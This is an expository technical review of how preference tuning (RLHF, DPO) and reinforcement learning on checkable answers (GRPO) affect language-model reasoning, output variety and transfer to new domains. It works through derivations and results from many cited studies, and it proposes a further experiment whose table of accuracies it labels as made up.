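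Even the A* chains did not give the models a general search procedure. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on maps where the shortest route has many turns. On larger maps, the model trained on A* chains solved 11% of those that required five turns and 1% of those that required eight. Map size alone can't explain this, because on familiar sizes the model still solved only 46% with five turns and 10% with eight. A program that runs A* would solve all of them. Longer searches give a model more chances to make a mistake, but the training maps had also rarely required so many turns.

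Some of these failures were easy to repair. When the shortest route used all four directions, the A* model solved 17% of larger maps, and training on 1,000 more maps of that kind raised this to 55%. The model could learn to find such routes, but writing out a search algorithm's steps had not been enough to teach it.

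## Does preference tuning make reasoning more brittle?

Preference tuning usually makes a model's answers more alike, and it has raised some reasoning scores and lowered others. There is still no good evidence on whether it makes reasoning fail more often on unfamiliar subjects or in unfamiliar styles. People who call tuned models "brittle" may mean that their answers vary less, that they score lower on reasoning tests, or that they fail more often on unfamiliar subjects or styles, but evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model can give almost the same answer each time it is asked a question and still be right about new subjects.

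### What preference tuning optimises

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts which of two answers people prefer. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Equal scores thus mean an even split, and a lead of 0.41 means that 60% of raters prefer y.

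Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

(average reward) − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the tuned model and π₀ the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers y that the tuned model gives to a prompt x. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the best solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if it was nonsense that the reward model happened to overrate.

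With the penalty, the best solution is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The policy π\* multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π\* is optimal, we can solve the equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π\*, so π\* maximises the objective.

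*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced another route to the same target, known as DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The two answers in a pair have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

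−log σ(β · log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This raises the probability of w relative to l, compared with the starting model.

In practice, the two methods can give different results. RLHF scores new answers that the model writes during training, while DPO normally learns from a fixed set of pairs. If every label for a pair favours the same answer, DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling as that answer becomes more probable relative to the other, so training can push the difference too far. The 2023 DPO paper left open how well DPO generalises out of distribution compared with an explicit reward model.

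The tuning objective gives a reason to suspect brittleness. Both the reward and the penalty are averages over the prompts used in tuning, so neither directly controls how the model's answers to other kinds of prompt change. Only testing the model on those prompts can show whether its answers get better or worse.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The difference in reward is log(0.6 / 0.4), so after ideal training the first phrasing is (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) times as likely as the second.

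| β | Ratio | First phrasing | Second phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version of this result for RLHF and DPO. The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes a probability of 99.9999%. Real training usually stops before this optimum, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

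Reasoning can suffer when a model loses a method, though not when it only loses a phrasing. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work for this problem, and the starting model uses each method half the time, at least one of 16 attempts is almost certain to use coordinates before tuning. After ideal tuning with β = 0.1, the chance falls to 24%, and it is still only 89% with 128 attempts.

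They tested this on the open model Mistral-7B by comparing ordinary DPO with their own version, which has separate settings for variety and for closeness to the starting model. Both versions trained on the same preference data and made 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems but fell behind on hard ones when the number of attempts was large. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the more varied model beat it by 10% with 128 attempts and matched its 128-attempt result with only 84. This is decent evidence that narrowing can prevent someone who samples many times from finding solutions, but that person also needs a way to recognise the right one.

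The same sharpening can also make a single answer more reliable. Suppose a model gets a problem right 80% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the right answer to the wrong one. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning raises its success rate to 97%. But if 55% prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it is more neatly written, the success rate falls to 35%. The effect on reasoning therefore depends heavily on what the raters reward.

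### Which training stage narrows the answers?

The best-known early study found that better generalisation came with less varied answers. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models, including on instructions with several steps that build on each other. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained with RLHF did better than those trained only with supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new inputs, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar. However, the RLHF models' answers to any one prompt were much more alike, and by some measures their answers to different prompts were also more alike.

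Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and logical claims, which can change separately. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning have different effects on variety in the next token and in whole answers.

More recent evidence suggests that preference tuning is often blamed for a loss of variety in outputs that happened earlier in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this variety in 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The Think models write a long chain of thought, and the Instruct models answer directly. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's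 variety.

| Olmo 3 line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think models lost most of their variety when they learned to imitate 2.3 million chains of thought from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. That left little variety for DPO to remove, and on three mathematics and coding tasks DPO slightly increased it. DPO had a much larger effect on the Instruct models, whose fine-tuning data came from more sources. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety in its own fine-tuning. Still, it is good evidence that variety depends on the training examples as well as the training method.

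Some of the variety that tuning removes is wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on the short programs of MBPP and 83% on a test of following exact instructions. On GSM8K, all the models, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Tuning had made the tuned models more reliable on each attempt, and they could still reach the answers.

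Switching off the Think models' chain of thought lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry but did not bring back the lost variety. This suggests that the narrowing is in the models' weights and not caused by the format. However, all these measurements compare only the final answers, so they can't show whether the models also use fewer methods of reasoning.

### Gains and losses on reasoning tests

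For the Think model, preference tuning barely affected accuracy on school mathematics. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, the fine-tuned model solved 92%, and the final model, after both DPO and reinforcement learning, solved 93%. Because fine-tuning left so little room for improvement, we can infer little from these scores about how DPO would affect a weaker model.

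Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, found large gains and large losses. They trained Llama3-8B for mathematics and Qwen3-8B for programming, using DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF) and several other methods. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
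| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.4 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.4 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (newer competition problems) | 40.5 | 37.8 | 24.1 |

The gain of about 12 points on GSM8K is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems, but it is less clear how much of it comes from preference tuning. According to the paper, the supervised baseline was trained on mathematics data, but according to its appendix, the other methods started from a public fine-tuned version of Llama, which may be a different model. PPO training also used mathematics questions, whereas DPO training used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences. The DPO result is therefore more interesting, because it suggests that training on preferences about many kinds of answer can improve performance in mathematics.

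The loss of 16 points on LiveCodeBench is the clearest case here of DPO lowering a reasoning score. Jin and colleagues attribute it to offline over-optimisation, meaning that DPO fitted its fixed set of preference pairs too closely. That would explain why PPO lost much less, but they also added a small training term to PPO that kept the model close to its pretraining text, which could also have limited the loss. DPO lost almost 7 points on HumanEval too, an old and widely used test, so the drop on LiveCodeBench's newer problems may not mean that DPO mainly damages performance on unfamiliar material. All these results come from a single training run per method, so another run could give different numbers.

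Preference tuning can't replace the training that gives a model its ability. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to specialise a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in statistics. When they started from the base model, it never developed meaningful statistical reasoning, even after instruction training and preference tuning. Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned version worked, and preference tuning with DPO then gave stable and effective results, better than those of another preference method. A final round of training on exam-style questions had to be extremely light, or the model forgot what it had learned.

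### What does safety training cost?

The idea that making a model more helpful or harmless reduces its ability is older than reasoning models. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the first thorough study of it found that RLHF lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The most successful remedy in that study was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes another remedy, keeping some of the original text prediction in the training, which substantially reduces the tax. Jin and colleagues used this safeguard with PPO.

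*Safety Tax* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in reasoning models. Reasoning training made a model better at reasoning but less safe. Later safety training restored its safety but lowered its reasoning ability. According to the survey, in experiments with two safety datasets, the one that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

These findings are evidence that later training can damage reasoning, but only weak evidence that preference tuning does, because much of this safety training is supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe answers, with no comparison between better and worse answers. The form of the examples may also matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. It also describes methods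 that, during safety training, freeze the weights most important for reasoning.

The tax may be avoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training. It proposes to prevent this by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then selecting moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers that a program can check. Comparing the same model before and after training is the right way to measure a loss of reasoning, but a single overall score would not show whether the loss was concentrated in unfamiliar subjects or styles.

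### Preference-tuned models in a new domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, carried out a broader test in January. They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, in one domain and tested them in another:

- Summaries, from informal Reddit posts to news articles
- Helpful answers, from engineering questions to cooking questions
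- Safe answers, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm

They compared five methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO train the model on a fixed set of answers. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. PPO and GRPO use new answers that the model writes during training, and GRPO scores each one against others for the same prompt. For summaries, GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's version was better than one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries when that model had been trained only on Reddit posts.

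| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 60% | 36% | 24 |
| Followed by ORPO | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Followed by KTO | 81% | 51% | 30 |
| Followed by DPO | 90% | 58% | 32 |
| Followed by GRPO | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| Followed by PPO | 44% | 60% | −15 |

DPO raised the score on news articles from 36% with supervised fine-tuning to 58%. The gap between its Reddit and news scores widened only because its score on Reddit posts rose even more. The paper is therefore only partly right to conclude that DPO and the other fixed-data methods over-specialise because they have the largest gaps. PPO had no such gap, but it scored lower on Reddit posts than the fine-tuned model it started from. On news articles, DPO, GRPO and PPO were about equally good.

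The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The scores compare the model's summaries with human ones, which differ between the two domains, and Llama had a gap of 29 points before any tuning. With Olmo, DPO on Reddit data alone left a gap of one point, since it hardly changed either score.

Training on the new domain helped most. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news articles and treated them as the preferred answers. DPO on these pairs raised Llama's score on news to 79%, and supervised fine-tuning alone reached 83%. But about 10% of the DPO model's summaries began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. The larger model used that opening just as often. The best scores in the new domain therefore came with the least varied style, which makes it hard to treat variety as a measure of how well a model generalises.

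The cooking questions better illustrate how a style can carry over to the wrong subject. The model tuned on engineering answers wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of fire when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The usual judge did not penalise this. A second judge, told to penalise answers in the wrong professional style, lowered the DPO model's score by 3.8 points and that of the model with supervised fine-tuning alone by 3.0 points, so most of the mismatch probably didn't come from preference tuning.

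The safety test shows that preference tuning can also undo earlier training. After supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's safe answers, Olmo gave safe responses to 96% of requests about violence. DPO on data from the same source lowered this to 63%, but KTO and ORPO did not have this effect.

None of these tasks requires a chain of deductions or calculations. Karouzos and colleagues warn that the drawbacks of tuning may differ for tasks such as programming. Their results show that a preference for certain kinds of answer can carry over to new domains, but they don't show what happens to the steps of an argument in those domains.

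### The same mathematics in a new prompt or in Spanish

Jin and colleagues' mathematics tests bear more directly on whether preference tuning makes reasoning more brittle. The researchers gave the tuned models GSM8K problems with an added request for step-by-step reasoning, and GSM8K problems in Spanish. They also used MATH-500 and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO | Robust variant |
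|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.4 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K, changed prompt | 64.8 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K, Spanish | 63.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| GPQA | 24.8 | 25.8 | 20.7 | 27.3 |

DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning barely shrank with the new prompt, from 12.5 points to 11.6. This counts against the idea that tuning improves answers to only one wording of the prompt. However, requests to reason step by step are very common, so this hardly tests an unfamiliar style.

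In Spanish, DPO's lead was only 2.8 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 problems, so the lead would be seven more correct answers, which could easily be chance. A gain as large as the one in English would have been about 31 more, so much of the English improvement seems not to have carried over to Spanish. PPO shows the same pattern, but both comparisons use the same supervised baseline, so they don't independently confirm each other. Spanish accuracy did not fall, and the gap between the languages widened because English improved more, which is not a reason to call the tuned models more brittle.

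DPO's fall on GPQA is very weak evidence that preference tuning harms reasoning. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and all the models in the table scored close to that. Since the models couldn't do the test before tuning, it can't show whether tuning damaged their ability. The fall is also small. The reported scores fit a set of 198 questions, of which DPO got eight fewer right than supervised fine-tuning did.

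The last column shows a method that Jin and colleagues designed to cope with such shifts. It divides each answer into up to eight segments, cutting where the model gave the chosen token a low probability, and trains hardest on the segments with the largest loss. In one example, the task is to find the cost of 60 yogurts at $5 for four. The method it builds on stopped at the number of packs and answered 15, while the robust variant also multiplied by the price and answered 75. The robust variant did best of the models in the table on GSM8K and MATH-500, which are in English, but in Spanish it got only one more problem right than DPO did, so the difference between the languages remained.

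### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether preference tuning makes reasoning fail on unfamiliar subjects or styles. A direct test would take one model and compare its reasoning before and after tuning, using new subjects and several styles. Jin and colleagues varied the prompt and the language but used only ordinary school mathematics problems. Kirk and colleagues changed the domain but tested summarisation and instruction following rather than reasoning. Sclar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, was sensitive to layout, but did not compare it with an untuned version.

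Olmo 3 would suit the experiment well because its developers published the model from just before and just after DPO, along with the training data. The test could use deduction puzzles like those in PrOntoQA, half about familiar animals and half about invented ones. Each puzzle would appear in several styles, such as textbook prose, a casual message and Spanish, with the facts and their order unchanged. Here is one possible result, with made-up accuracies for two of the styles.

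| Subject | Stage | Textbook prose | Casual message | Loss from casual wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Before tuning | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Familiar | After tuning | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Invented | Before tuning | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Invented | After tuning | 84% | 66% | 18 points |

This result would support the claim. Tuning would have tripled the loss of accuracy from casual wording, but only for invented subjects. An ordinary benchmark in textbook prose would show only that tuning had improved the model. If each score for the invented subjects came from 1,000 separate puzzles, the 12-point increase in that loss would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 3-point increase would take over 3,000 puzzles per score.

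The researchers would also need a control model that gets further supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers. If this model became just as sensitive to style, the cause would be the answers themselves rather than the preference objective. They should repeat the tuning several times with different values of β, check the steps of each proof, and sample many answers to each puzzle. If the model still found the right proof in some of its attempts, tuning would have made that proof rarer without removing the model's ability to produce it.

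A further version could train one group of models on pairs where the better answer is always in confident, polished prose, and another on pairs where the better answer's style varies. Von Recum and colleagues found that several reasoning models did worse after their chains of thought were rewritten in more confident prose. If raters reward that style, preference tuning might produce the same weakness, and this comparison would test whether varying the style prevents it.

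## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers carry over to new subjects?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has often carried over between mathematics and programming, but much less to subjects such as medicine and law. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. The evidence suggests that models can learn new combinations of familiar skills this way, but mostly when they already succeed at them occasionally or have practised simpler ones first.

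### How group relative policy optimisation works

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. For each training question:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

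The strength of the push on answer i depends on its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G),

where rᵢ is its reward and G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose a model answers 7 × 26 four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
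|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 192 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 172 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 156 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so if the model reached 182 through a false step, training would make that step more probable too.

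PPO, the older method, needs a second model to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average score instead. GRPO also limits the size of each update, and many versions penalise distance from the starting model, as preference tuning does.

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) point out in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the model's answers to such a question can change only as a side effect of training on other questions. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one correct answer in a group of 16, but if it is right once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%.

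### Which subjects gained?

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of transfer between subjects. They compared 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning with the versions from before that training, most of which had already been tuned in other ways. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" subjects (medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables). On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. The table shows some individual results.

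| Model | Training subject | Change in that subject | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-8B | Mathematics and programming | +7.0 | −26.4 |
| Fino1-8B | Finance | −3.8 | −27.9 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 3B | Programming | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B | Programming | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 14B | Programming | +25.0 | +24.3 |

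The averages depend heavily on a few models. Without the three that lost more than 20 points in other subjects, the average changes would be +1.2 points in the training subjects and +1.3 elsewhere. Leaving out the worst results isn't a fair summary either, but it shows that the overall averages are a poor guide to how a typical model did. The three Absolute Zero models used the same method at different sizes and had very different results.

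Models trained only on programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. But models trained on programming, mathematics or both lost 0.3 points on average in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

These models differed in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three of their own. They started each one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trained it with GRPO on 40,000 problems from one subject area.

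| Training subject | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gain | Gain | Loss |
| Programming | Weak or inconsistent | Gain | Loss |
| Knowledge-intensive subjects | Gain | No clear change | Loss |

None of the three models had a statistically significant gain over the other two subject areas combined. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap between the two widened during training before levelling off. A different algorithm gave a similar result. When Hu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics training raised accuracy by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, and both gains were significant. They stress that the gap was still about 5 points, but this result is very different from the earlier one because accuracy in the other subjects rose instead of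 falling.

They attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning, since mathematics and programming follow precise steps while legal and medical questions require interpretation. A simpler explanation for the missing gains is that many of those questions depend on facts the model doesn't know, and rewarding correct answers can't supply them. This would also explain why the model trained on knowledge-intensive subjects didn't improve at them.

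Some of the losses may be scoring errors. On PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", Fino1-8B scored 1.3% and its starting model 3.3%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the grading program probably failed to recognise most answers from both models.

The gain depends on the starting model as well as the subject. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on competition mathematics and by 5.2 on a pharmacology test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 points in mathematics but 16.7 in pharmacology. Part of Qwen's gain may come from recovering ability it already had, as in the earlier experiments with templates.

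Reinforcement learning seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, a 2025 study of transfer from mathematics, found that models trained with reinforcement learning kept probabilities consistently closer to those of their starting models than models trained with supervised fine-tuning did. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mainly restores out-of-distribution ability that the model lost during earlier supervised fine-tuning. If so, a model that improves on unfamiliar problems could be regaining an ability it had before.

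### One attempt or many?

To find out whether training adds abilities, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model might answer each problem correctly in 5% of its attempts, while a trained model might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest.

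| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. But it can no longer solve 40% of the problems, each of which the base model would almost certainly solve within 64 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training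 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

One objection is that a model given many attempts could guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model produced at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 such GSM8K problems it solved, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Luck therefore can't be the main explanation, though the AIME sample is tiny.

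"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the base model sets an upper limit on what a model trained from it with reinforcement learning can do. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. A model that had instead learned from the chains of thought of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Small models can thus learn new methods from a teacher, even if these reinforcement learning runs did not produce any.

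Song and colleagues help explain why the trained models fell behind. They counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning, then compared this with how many the untrained model solved when it generated the same number of answers. The model in training solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. As it settled on answers to the questions it could solve, its answers to the unsolved ones also became less varied, which made it less likely to find a correct one. Rewarding rare answers reduced this problem and improved accuracy.

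### Can training only reweight what is already there?

Ni and colleagues turn the idea of an upper limit into a theorem. They start from the objective used in preference tuning but replace the preference score with a reward of 1 or 0. If Q is the base model's chance of answering a question correctly, the chance after ideal training is

Q · a / (1 − Q + Q · a), where a = exp(1/β)

and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. With β = 0.1, a is about 22,000.

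| Chance before training | Chance after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 95.7% |
| One in a million | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% |
| Zero | Zero |

GRPO training multiplies a small chance of finding a solution by at most a fixed factor, so it can't raise a chance of zero. Ni and colleagues conclude that it can't discover completely new solutions.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Language models give almost every text some probability, as the paper acknowledges, so the last row rarely applies. The second row shows that "reweighting" can turn an answer nobody would see in practice into the usual one. The limit also depends on the penalty, which some training runs leave out, including those Yue and colleagues used to compare algorithms.

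The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Learning from an easy question can make the model more likely to solve a harder one, so it starts to produce correct answers to the harder question that can be rewarded. The theorem doesn't describe this process, which is the most plausible way for reinforcement learning to build a new ability.

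Ni and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on strings of five characters. One operation replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other rotated the string. Models pretrained only on problems that applied the same operation twice scored zero on problems that combined the two, and GRPO did not help. When 2.5% of the pretraining examples combined the operations, accuracy was 75% before GRPO, which added up to 10 points. Models trained on one-step and two-step problems also failed on three-step problems, even after GRPO on three-step problems.

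These results fit the theorem, but, as in DataAlchemy, the narrow training data alone may explain the failures. One result also contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that GRPO brings no improvement without pretraining on the new task. Models pretrained only on two-step and three-step problems scored zero on one-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems raised their score by about 6 points.

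### Can models learn new combinations?

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities comes from tasks that require combining known skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions that transform strings, without showing it any combination such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a 2026 paper that reuses 24 of these functions, also reports that reinforcement learning improved results on combinations absent from every stage of the model's training.

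*Select and Improve* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on algebra problems that each chained together several smaller ones. Training on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model had first been fine-tuned on two-part examples. Without that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could already solve the individual parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

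*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a likely reason for the difference. Its tasks chained four string operations drawn from a set of 21. Reinforcement learning alone never reached 3% accuracy. After a warm-up on worked combinations, the model solved about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50% with half as many training tokens. When correct answers are this rare, most of GRPO's groups of sampled answers contain none, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model may have succeeded by chance more often.

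Training on combinations has also helped larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
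| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

This is good evidence that training on pairs carries over to longer chains. It doesn't settle the dispute about new abilities, because all the models could already solve many of these chains, and average accuracy can rise even if a model solves no problems that were previously beyond it.

Longer chains can also be harder just because they're long. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate the effects of length and structure using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They treated each solution as a tree. For example, (8 − 5) × (6 + 1) splits the work evenly, while 9 − (8 − (6 − 1)) nests each step inside the last. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had in training, as well as new tree shapes. Structure still affected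 difficulty, as the models learned balanced trees first and remained unreliable on trees that nest to the right, even when the number of nested levels was the same.

Practising skills separately has been much less effective than practising them in combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed on problems that combined two of those skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on individual skills did not reliably teach models to combine them, although practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills too.

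### Has training solved problems the base model never solved?

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They report that much longer reinforcement learning produced strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling.

A finite number of failures can't show that the base model had no chance of solving a problem. If it fails 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The claim that training only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts, since even random typing would produce a solution eventually. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two, it's reasonable to call that a new ability.

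*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well, so repeated sampling from the base model already solved most of the problems that training could have helped with. Experiments with invented functions leave more room for improvement.

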